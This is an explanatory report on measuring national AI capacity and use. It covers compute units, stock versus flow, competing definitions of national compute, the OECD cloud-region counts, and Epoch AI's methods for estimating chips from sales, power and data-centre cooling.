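# Measuring National Capacity and Use of AI Systems: Compute, Deployed Agents and Their Output

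## What governments want to know about AI capacity, and the basic units

A country's AI capacity is the amount of work that AI systems could do for it with the chips, electricity and models it can call on. Its AI use is the amount of work those systems are doing now. Interest in measuring both grew around 2020, when dozens of governments were writing national AI strategies. Saurabh Mishra and Keith Strier reviewed forty of these strategies for the Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*. On average, they had 23,202 words, of which only 269 were about the hardware that AI runs on. Mishra and Strier wrote that no government leader could say how much of that hardware the country had, how this compared with other countries, or whether it was enough. The gap in the data was real, although Strier was a vice-president of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and so had an interest in governments worrying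 about it.

A minister might ask how much AI work the country can do and how much it is doing. An engineer will answer with a number of chips, a grid operator with megawatts, and a cloud company with the volume of text its models process. The labour ministry would like the answer in jobs. Each answer can be correct, but no fixed rate converts one into another.

Even for a single kind of machine, the choice of unit can reverse a ranking. *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that in November 2022 China had 32% of the machines on the standard list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and the United States had 25%. But the United States had 44% of their combined performance, and China had 11%.

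Analysts at Morgan Stanley have proposed a single national figure called Gross Domestic Intelligence. According to Digital Today, it is based on a country's access to AI chips, network equipment and data centres. It measures equipment, unlike gross domestic product, which measures what an economy produces in a year, so a country could raise its score with chips that stand idle.

### One errand and its units

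Suppose a bookkeeper at a building firm asks an AI system to compare last month's supplier invoices with the delivery notes and draft a letter about each overcharge. The system is an AI agent, meaning that it pursues a goal over many steps, using tools. It opens files, runs calculations, checks the results and goes on to the next step. If it works for twenty minutes, it has run for a third of an agent-hour.

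The agent contains a language model, which reads and writes text in tokens, pieces somewhat shorter on average than an English word. Suppose the errand takes 500,000 tokens. Most of these are in the invoices and notes that the model reads, some of them several times. The letters it writes account for a tiny part.

Running a finished model in this way is called inference, and the process that built the model, months earlier, is called training. A training run needs far more computation than any single errand, but the OECD explains that inference typically needs more in total over a model's life because people use the model again and again. Developers need chips for both. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its 2025 computing for inference and the other half for research and training, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that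 estimates how many AI chips exist and who has them.

AI models process text by doing arithmetic. One FLOP is one operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is that processing a token takes two FLOP for every parameter (adjustable number in the model) used. With 100 billion such parameters, a token takes 200 billion FLOP and the bookkeeper's errand takes 10^17 FLOP.

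Data centres do this arithmetic on AI accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs that carry out many operations at once. Their speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has a top speed of about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that is good enough for much AI work. At that speed, the errand would take one chip 50 seconds. "Compute" means the computing power available for training or running models.

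A country's accelerators come from different makers and years, so a simple count is a poor measure of their computing capacity. The total is usually converted into a number of H100s instead. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) does this by comparing each chip's highest performance rating at 8-bit or higher precision with the H100's. By this measure, 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100, and the roughly 600,000 Ascend 910C chips it attributes to Huawei for 2025 equal about 460,000 H100s.

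The H100-equivalent has a known weakness because it is based on 8-bit computing power, while an accelerator producing text spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory or from neighbouring chips. In November 2026, Jason Li reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running collection of findings, on an index that includes memory and chip-to-chip communication. By that index, capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. A ministry that counted only H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth.

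### From chips to effects

Chips and electricity produce computation, which produces tokens, which produce finished tasks, which may produce money or military advantage, with some loss at every step.

Chips deliver less computation than their number and rated speed suggest, and the first reason is delay. You and colleagues estimate the number of chips sold, but note that a chip may not reach a working data centre until some time after the sale. It cannot compute anything until it has power. Even after chips are connected, they sit idle when customers are asleep and reach only a fraction of their rated speed when busy.

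The number of tokens this computation yields depends on the model and on how the operator runs the chip. By the rule of thumb above, a model with twice as many active parameters produces half as many tokens. A chip produces the most tokens per second when it serves many users at once, as Tom's Hardware explains in an account of the InferenceMAX benchmark, a nightly test of AI hardware and software, but each user then usually gets a slower answer. The number of tokens one H100 can produce therefore varies, and computation used for training produces none for customers.

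Tokens can be wasted too. The bookkeeper's agent may read the same file six times, or follow a wrong idea for ten minutes and start again. A failed task can use as many tokens as a successful one, and often uses more. A better model may finish the same task with fewer tokens, so token counts can fall while output rises.

Up to this point one can write the chain as a formula:

finished tasks per day = (full-speed operations per second × 86,400 seconds × share of chips running × share of hours busy × share of full speed reached × share of tasks that succeed) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per task)

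With no losses, 1,000 H100-equivalents would finish about 1.73 million errands like the bookkeeper's a day. The total falls to about 163,000, less than a tenth of that, if 90% of the chips are running, they are busy 60% of the time, they reach 25% of full speed and 70% of the errands succeed. If the agents also use two million tokens per errand where half a million would do, it falls to about 41,000. These percentages are illustrative, but none is extreme, and an inventory of chips doesn't include any of them.

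Nobody has a comparable formula for the last link. The agent may draft the letters in twenty minutes, but they may then wait a week for the manager's signature. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) summarises the OECD's Economic Outlook of December 2026, which says that faster work on single tasks does not automatically make a firm more productive when other activities hold up its output. The OECD estimated that AI adoption so far has created scope for 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, but cautioned that much of this is still potential. The same problem arises in measuring military effect. An agent that finds a flaw in an enemy's network achieves little if the enemy repairs the flaw before anyone has permission to exploit it.

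### Stock and flow, capacity and use

A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, and a flow is an amount per period. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. That total is a stock (strictly, a running total of sales), while the chips sold in one quarter are a flow.

People easily confuse the stock of compute with annual installations, because both grow fast and at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and that new installations in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024. If the stock was 100 at the start of 2025, it was 300 at the end, so 200 was added during 2025 and about 74 during 2024. Assuming nothing was scrapped, the stock at the start of 2024 was about 26. The stock's growth therefore slowed from almost fourfold in 2024 to threefold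 in 2025, even though annual installations nearly tripled.

FLOP/s is a confusing unit because it is expressed per second but describes a stock, the capacity of the installed chips whether or not they are running. A car's horsepower is similarly unchanged when the car is parked. Megawatts can describe either the power a site's grid connection allows or the power the site draws at a given moment.

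| Quantity | Usual unit | Stock or flow | Capacity or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | H100-equivalents, FLOP/s | Stock | Capacity |
| Grid connections | Megawatts | Stock | Capacity |
| Electricity consumed | Megawatt-hours per year | Flow | Use |
| Text processed | Tokens per day | Flow | Use |
| Agents running at one moment | Number of agents | Stock | Use |
| Running time of agents | Agent-hours per month | Flow | Use |
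| Finished work | Tasks per month | Flow | Use |

Figures on AI use can be a poor guide to demand. In most OECD and G20 countries, between 60% and 75% of adults use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% of individuals use it daily for work, as Nairametrics reports from an OECD survey of nearly 70,000 adults. Low daily use does not necessarily mean there is spare capacity. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of inference. Both findings can be true if a minority of heavy users, with agents running for hours, account for much of the demand. Where capacity is short, records of use show how much suppliers could deliver rather than how much customers wanted, which is harder to observe.

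### Four reasons to measure

For industrial planning, a ministry needs to know how many H100-equivalents its companies and universities can get over the next several years, and at what price. Ownership is a poor guide to access. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies.

Grid planners need to know how many megawatts data centres will draw at a particular substation in the worst hour of the year. Compute measured in H100-equivalents is a poor guide to this because newer chips do more computation per watt. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's power capacity grew nine- or tenfold, from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its compute grew about 17-fold, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. A forecast that assumed power would grow as fast as compute would have overestimated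 it by nearly a factor of two. Direct figures for electricity use are also hard to get. The head of the US government's energy statistics agency called data centres a part of the economy "that we don't have a lot of visibility into", according to CNA's March 2026 report *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*.

To answer questions about jobs, a labour ministry has to know which tasks AI systems finish, in which occupations, and whether a person would otherwise have done them. Two countries with the same number of chips could have very different answers if one rents its chips out for training and the other uses them to run customer service.

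For security purposes, averages and totals matter less. A defence ministry wants to know how much AI an opponent could run at once, with which model, and who could switch off the machines the ministry's own forces depend on. A few thousand chips running a model that is very good at breaking into networks may be a bigger concern than a hundred thousand chips serving chatbots.

### What governments knew in 2023, and know now

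The OECD found in 2023 that no country had "sufficient data on, or a targeted plan for, national AI compute capacity". Its experts had also tried to define a single unit for all AI compute, but concluded that the mixture of hardware and software was too complex. Organisations often lacked data on their own AI compute too. Of 118 respondents to the OECD's survey, 27% measured it, another 22% did so irregularly, and the rest had no measures or did not know.

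The OECD's blueprint groups what a government should find out under three headings. Capacity covers how much compute is available and how much of it people use, now and in future. Effectiveness covers whether the country can use its compute well, which depends on skilled staff, laws, research and affordable access. Resilience covers security, sovereignty (whose laws apply to the machines, and who owns them) and sustainability, including whether the power grid can cope. The list of questions holds up well, but it reflects when it was written. The responsible committee approved the text in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the questions cover hardware, skills and supply chains but not tokens or agents, which come between compute and output.

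By December 2026 the gap has narrowed, though only partly because of official statistics. The OECD now records which AI chips the big cloud companies offer in which places, but not how many. China's government has published national token figures, and the US energy statistics agency proposed on 27 November a yearly survey of data centres of one megawatt or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The fullest public estimate of how chips are distributed among countries comes from a private organisation, Epoch AI, which estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) also used Epoch AI's data to compare countries' large AI clusters, and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

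## Whose compute counts as a country's: location, ownership and use

The estimate that 72% of recently added AI compute is in the United States assigns each chip to the country where it ends up. A trade ministry might prefer to count the chips that its companies own, including those abroad. A science ministry might care only about what its researchers can rent. "National compute" has at least four meanings:

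- chips on the territory, whoever owns or uses them;
- chips that national firms own, anywhere in the world;
- chips that residents use, meaning the country's people, companies and public bodies, again anywhere in the world;
- chips that the state could direct in an emergency, by making the operator drop its current jobs and run others.

### A data centre in Norway

Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in Norway with 10,000 H100-equivalents and rents them to customers in France. On average, the customers use 6,000 of them, and the other 4,000 are idle, kept available for peak hours.

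| Meaning | Norway | United States | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the territory | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Owned by national firms | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Used by residents, on average | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Directable in an emergency | up to 10,000, disputed | up to 10,000, disputed | close to 0 |

If every country counted the chips on its territory, the national figures would add up to the world total. Counting by ownership would give the same total as long as each chip has one owner. The total would be lower if countries counted only the chips they use, because idle chips have no user. It could be higher if they counted the chips each government expects to command in an emergency, because two governments may be counting on the same ones.

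The table simplifies ownership. A technology company may share ownership of its chips with outside investors through a joint venture, or pledge a data centre as security for a loan. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* generally assigns the chips in such cases to the technology company, regardless of strict legal title, because the aim is to identify who controls them.

Measuring by use requires deciding which user to count. The French customer may be a software firm whose own customers live in Morocco. A statistician would assign the use to France if counting the company that pays for the chips, or to Morocco if counting the person who reads the answer. Contracts also affect how much capacity a country has. If the French customers have reserved all 10,000 chips around the clock, France's capacity at the site is 10,000 although its use is 6,000.

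Emergency direction is the hardest of the four to measure. Norway could stop the machines by sending in the police or cutting the electricity. To use them for something else, it would need the operator's staff and passwords, and a model to run, perhaps one that its developer has never released. The American government would act through the company. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that international law recognises both routes, because a state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. The United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Those laws concern access to data, and commandeering the chips would go considerably further. When claims conflict, the outcome depends on who can enforce an order, whether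 the company cooperates and what the governments have agreed beforehand. France is in the weakest position, because its customers could lose the service through a decision by either of the other two governments.

A government that wants a figure for this fourth meaning has to specify a scenario, because the power to stop 10,000 chips for a day is very different from the power to run its own work on them for six months.

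ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has been using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. American export rules restrict the sale of such chips to China, but this arrangement was legal. The chips count as Malaysian by location but Chinese by use.

### The OECD's count of cloud regions

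Official statistics have started with where compute is located. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, a 2025 OECD working paper by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, sets out a method for one class of compute, the public cloud. "Public" means that any paying customer can rent the machines on demand, not that the state owns them. *The geography of AI compute*, the OECD's summary of the paper, attributes the choice of public cloud partly to its users, such as small firms, universities and government agencies, and partly to convenience, since cloud companies publish far more about their services than owners of private clusters do.

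The method covers nine providers, which receive more than 70% of the world's spending on public cloud. OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country* lists them as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google from the United States, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei from China, and OVH, Hetzner and Exoscale from Europe.

The researchers count cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres in one area. Providers list their regions publicly because customers have to choose one when they rent a machine. The researchers use the providers' websites and customer menus to identify the regions and record which types of AI accelerator each one offers. They then sort the regions by whether those chips suit training or only inference, and add up the results for each country.

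*Compute North vs. Compute South*, a pilot study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, sorted countries by the Nvidia chips available in six providers' regions as of October 2023. It looked for five chips, but no region offered the H800 or A800, which were versions made for China. That left the H100, the A100 (2020) and the V100 (2017). The study classed countries with at least one region offering H100s or A100s, which are suitable for training, as "Compute North". Countries with nothing better than V100s, which are more relevant to inference, were "Compute South", and the rest of the world was "Compute Desert".

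The pilot found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, of which 101, in 30 economies, offered at least one of the chips. Thirteen OECD members had chips suitable for training, four more (Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey) had only the older V100, and the remaining 21 had none of the chips. China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, 27 to 22, but most of China's had only V100s. Of the world's nine regions with H100s, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

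Norway had one cloud region and no AI chips in it, which put it among the deserts. Yet Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on a database of AI data centres of ten megawatts or more, finds that most of Europe's AI compute is now in the Nordic countries. Three years of building explain some of the difference, and what each source covers may explain some of the rest. A cloud provider's list of services doesn't include private clusters, which a company builds for itself or rents whole to another. If the American company in the example above let its entire Norwegian site to a single French firm, the OECD's method would still count no AI compute there. The method misses government supercomputers for the same reason.

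The count's largest omission is the number of chips. A region counts once whether it has a few hundred accelerators or a hundred thousand. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins tried to fill this gap by interviewing ten experts, three of them from the big cloud companies, but none would or could give a figure. The companies treat the numbers as highly confidential. The interviewees generally agreed that an American region was likely to have more of any given chip than a region elsewhere, so the true distribution of chips is probably more lopsided than the count of regions. The pilot also left out Google's TPUs, for practical reasons. Epoch AI estimates that these amounted to almost four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a fifth of the AI compute sold by then.

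The OECD now publishes figures online using an automated version of the method. A program queries each provider's public interface and records the chips in every availability zone, a smaller unit within a region. Each zone's best chip determines its tier: training, fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model with further training), inference only, or no AI work. The V100 has moved up to the fine-tuning tier. The training tier now ranges from the A100 of 2020 to Nvidia's B300, so a zone with a few ageing chips can rank the same as one full of new ones. The list of providers also differs from the paper's. It includes Baidu, but Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave are still to be added. The OECD hopes to add energy consumption and data-centre capacity, which would give some idea of scale.

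Despite its gaps, the cloud-region method allows a clean comparison between territory and ownership, because the same regions can be sorted by either. The Oxford researchers behind the pilot repeated the count in 2025 with nine providers and found 132 regions with AI accelerators in 33 countries. Of these, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*. The American share is therefore about a fifth by location and two-thirds by operator.

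### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI counts chips by owner and, separately, by user. The count by owner starts from worldwide sales. Nvidia has disclosed several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' reported capital spending. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies, and Huawei's chips to China.

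The five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the companies with the largest data-centre fleets) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone had about a quarter. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, such as those ByteDance rents in Malaysia.

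In September 2026 Epoch AI added data on who uses compute. The data cover five frontier developers and include all the compute they use for research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
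| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The quality of the evidence varies a good deal from row to row. OpenAI published the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which Epoch AI converted into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks this figure against OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the main estimate. Anthropic's figure relies on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or a burst of growth late in the year could account for the difference, and Epoch AI allowed for a larger error in this estimate. Outsiders know roughly how many chips Google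 and Meta own, but can't see how each company divides them between its AI laboratory, its advertising systems and, at Google, its cloud customers. SpaceXAI's estimate has the narrowest interval because most of the company's chips are at two well-studied sites in Memphis.

Estimates of a developer's compute also depend on which arrangements are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, and Epoch AI leaves that compute out of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI counts similar arrangements between Anthropic and the cloud companies in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for the machines. These choices could change the two developers' figures by 10% to 25%.

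OpenAI rents its chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and in 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Neither owns many chips, most likely because they lack the money to pay for them before earning anything from them. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025, $6.8 billion, was already larger than its revenue of $4.5 billion. Google, which could draw on an established business, made about $90 billion of capital investments that year. Long contracts give a developer much of the security of ownership without the purchase price. This may be changing, since Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026.

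Renting also means that compute can change users quickly. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI) had built for itself. The location and owner stayed the same, so only a count by user would show the change, even though it determines whose models run on the chips.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. By then chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. If a chip takes three months from sale to operation, about 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had fewer than four million between them. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world total, but their frontier laboratories used perhaps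 only half of that.

"Less than half" is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the margin is small and depends on the installation delay. The five medians that Epoch AI published in September add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million. If installation takes six months instead of three, only about 12 million chips were running and the share rises to 51%.

Much of the remaining compute ranks posts and advertisements on social media. Some runs open-weight models or the models of smaller developers, and some generates images or does scientific work. A country could host many accelerators that never run a language model, let alone an agent. But the developers' share is likely to rise. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, they have about 80% within five years.

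Counting compute by the company that uses it credits OpenAI with chips that serve around a billion people, most of whom live outside the United States. None of Epoch AI's estimates divides compute by the country where the customers live, although this is the third of the four meanings and the closest to what a labour or science ministry wants to know.

### National shares and what they count

Published national shares differ by tens of percentage points, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's latest estimate, which is based on customs data and summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*, counts compute by territory. Its often quoted 2025 estimate also counts by territory but covers only large clusters of AI chips. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports a third set of figures, which the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan gave in September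 2026. These cover "computing capacity", apparently of every kind, not only AI accelerators.

| Source | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI compute added since 2022, by where it ended up | 72% | about 10% |
| Epoch AI, 2025, via NDTV | Large AI clusters, by location | about 75% | 14–15% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | AI compute, by owner | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% |
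| Richardson and colleagues | Data-centre capacity, by location | 54% | not given |
| Richardson and colleagues | Data-centre capacity, by location or operator | about 76% | not given |
| Wu, via Li, September 2026 | Computing capacity in general | 46% | 21% |

The American share of AI chips is about the same by location as by ownership. China's share is about twice as large by location, but the two estimates cover different periods and use different methods, so they are not enough to conclude that foreigners own half the chips in China. The choice of measure hardly matters for Europe because its total is so small. The Carnegie Endowment finds that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon-Anthropic cluster.

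Old figures also circulate with new dates. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts 90% of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China. CNAS updated the page in August 2026, but the figure comes from Epoch AI's cluster estimate of June 2025. GZERO Media also gives a figure of 90%, but for the share of world computing power under the "control" of American and Chinese technology, not the share located in the two countries.

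The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has predicted that the United States will account for 80% of global computing power by 2028 (IANS, *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*, 2026). Nobody can check this prediction without knowing how the share is defined. Richardson and colleagues estimate that American jurisdiction can already reach up to 80% of AI data centres. By Wu's count of general computing capacity, the United States has 46% and would have to reach 80% in two years.

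### Territory against control

The best argument for counting compute by territory is that it is feasible. Chips cross borders through customs, and data centres are large buildings with large electricity bills. But outsiders can locate only some of the compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI had located by July 2026, running or under construction, had about 27% of the world's AI compute, and that only three of the top sixty were in China. A government can count the compute on its own territory much more fully because it can send inspectors.

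Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue that location also matters legally, because a state can more easily impose its rules on machines within its borders than on machines abroad, where other governments may contest its orders. The OECD adds that local machines bring jobs, investment and shorter delays for nearby users.

Richardson and colleagues gathered public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, a proxy for computing capacity. The researchers could confirm a domestic operator for only 11% of the value. In many of these countries, a ministry that counted all the chips on its soil as sovereign would be including machines that an American company runs under American law.

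Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues that the United States should help friendly countries build data centres, because whoever supplies the world's compute gains leverage over the rules for its use. One of her examples is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a deal to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If compute is counted by territory, these chips would make the Emirates a major AI power. Egan supports the partnership on condition that safeguards keep the Emirates from overtaking the United States in compute.

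Control is much harder to measure. Richardson and colleagues get their 76% American share by adding the 54% of capacity on American soil to 48% of the remaining 46%. But they found no operator for 36% of the foreign investment value. American firms had about 75% of the value where the operator was known. If the same were true of the rest, the American share would be nearly 89%. Filling in the missing data on Chinese projects would lower the American share. Richardson and colleagues also point out that having a legal claim over an operator is very different from actually commanding its machines.

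It is also unclear what counts as control. Of the 185 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects that CNAS tracks, more than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, usually an American one. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. If dependence on a supplier counted as control, almost every data centre outside China would count as American, and the measure would no longer be useful for comparing countries.

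Territory is the better basis for a headline figure, because a chip's location is observable and two countries can't claim the same chip. Ownership and control should be reported alongside it for each site, and how much they matter depends on the purpose. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI sovereignty are you buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act takes this approach, with four tiers that require more European ownership and local hosting as the work becomes more sensitive. The owner's nationality is irrelevant to a grid planner in Norway, but it may determine whether a defence ministry can count the chips at all.

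A territorial register would still miss the compute that the French customers in the example use, because all of it is abroad. The World Bank describes compute as highly tradable and estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's exports of cloud computing, so most countries use machines abroad that their inspectors cannot visit. To learn how much foreign compute they use, countries would have to ask their own companies what they rent or ask the cloud companies whom they serve.

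## Estimating how much compute there is from chips, power and buildings

Getting companies to report how much compute they have takes legal powers, and their answers may be incomplete. Outsiders can instead estimate it from the revenue chipmakers report for their accelerators, the electricity those accelerators need, and satellite images of data centers, which need so much cooling that their fans are visible.

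### Chip sales and trade records

Most large chipmakers are listed companies that publish their revenue every quarter. To count Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts with the company's revenue from AI computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, and subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among Nvidia's chip models, using what executives tell investors about each model's share, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. The H100 and its successor, the H200, made up about 80% of sales in 2023 and 2024 and cost roughly $28,000 each in 2024. At that share and price, the year's revenue corresponds to about 2.8 million of these chips.

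Epoch AI's model can be checked against totals that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of the H100's generation outside China, and six million of the next generation, Blackwell. Each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon and Huang was counting the pieces, so the Blackwell total was three million chips. The model's estimates were 4.3 million for the older generation, which is 8% too high, and 2.54 million for Blackwell, which is 15% too low.

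Errors are larger when a company doesn't report chip revenue separately. In January 2026 Epoch AI put Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million. It had estimated from satellite images and company statements that two big sites held about a million, then scaled this up using rough guesses about their share of the total. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million.

Estimates for Chinese chips vary even more. For Huawei's Ascend 910C in 2025, they range from about 300,000 (Bloomberg) to 653,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 for all Ascend chips, although it may have counted only those made without imported parts. Epoch AI uses 600,000 for the 910C because SemiAnalysis published much more detail than the others. That is a sensible choice, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on one firm's research.

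Analysts can estimate the world total from sales figures, but they need customs records to divide it among countries. One estimate based on such records is that 72% of recently added compute is in the United States. A chip may cross several borders, first on its own and then inside a server, so analysts have to trace it to the final country. Customs records also omit smuggled chips.

### Electrical power

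Operators and utilities often disclose megawatts when they will not disclose chips. The conversion is simple:

H100-equivalents = power available to AI hardware ÷ power per H100-equivalent

The difficulty is in the second number, which changes every year. OpenAI has published its power capacity, and Epoch AI has converted it:

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
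|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.94 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.55 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1.09 kW |

An analyst who used the 2023 factor at the end of 2025 would have estimated OpenAI's compute at about 980,000 H100-equivalents, which is 44% too low. Even the 2025 average is out of date for new equipment. OpenAI added 1.3 GW and 1.36 million H100-equivalents that year, or 0.96 kW per H100-equivalent.

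The power needed per H100-equivalent falls with each generation of chips. A server with Nvidia's A100, from 2020, needs 812.5 watts per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and other equipment. An A100 has less than a third of the H100's 8-bit speed, so this comes to about 2.9 kW per H100-equivalent. The figure is 1.45 kW for the H100 and 0.83 kW for the GB200, a Blackwell chip.

Converting a developer's power into compute requires knowing which chips the developer has. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year contained the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, after a delay for installation. The falling factor in the table therefore comes from the model, and nobody has measured it at OpenAI's sites. OpenAI also rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the rounding error can be large relative to a total of 0.2 GW. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud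 spending agrees closely for 2025, but for 2024 it gives 506,000 H100-equivalents, almost a third more than the power method.

Anthropic's mix of chips is less certain, because the company uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. Amazon's Trainium2 needs about 1.33 kW per H100-equivalent. Raising its assumed share of Anthropic's power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100-equivalents. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the power figure, which came from a competitor.

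Estimates also depend on whether a power figure describes IT power or facility power. IT power is what the servers and network equipment can draw. Facility power includes cooling and lighting, and is typically about 1.3 times as high, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. OpenAI did not specify which it meant. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that it meant IT power, partly because OpenAI would have surprisingly few chips if it meant facility power. Epoch AI's interval for the end of 2025 allows for both possibilities.

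World totals have the same ambiguity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that these 15 million H100 equivalents need over 10 GW. Exactly 10 GW would be 0.67 kW per H100 equivalent, which is less than a GB200 server uses per H100 equivalent, and most of the stock was older, less efficient hardware. Either the stock needs several gigawatts more than 10 GW or the figure leaves out part of the equipment.

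### Buildings, permits and satellite images

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of a building's cooling system indicates how much power the chips inside can draw. Epoch AI uses this relationship to estimate the capacity of individual sites. Its researchers find a site through news reports, company announcements or satellite images, and check for three features that distinguish a data centre from a warehouse: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They then identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into megawatts.

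IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat that the cooling system removes from lights and power supplies. Facility power is IT power multiplied by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators, unless there is evidence for another value. To estimate chips from power, Epoch AI infers the chip type from who owns the site and when it opened. For example, a site that Microsoft opened in spring 2025 probably uses Nvidia B200s.

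At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion. Few checks agree this closely. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

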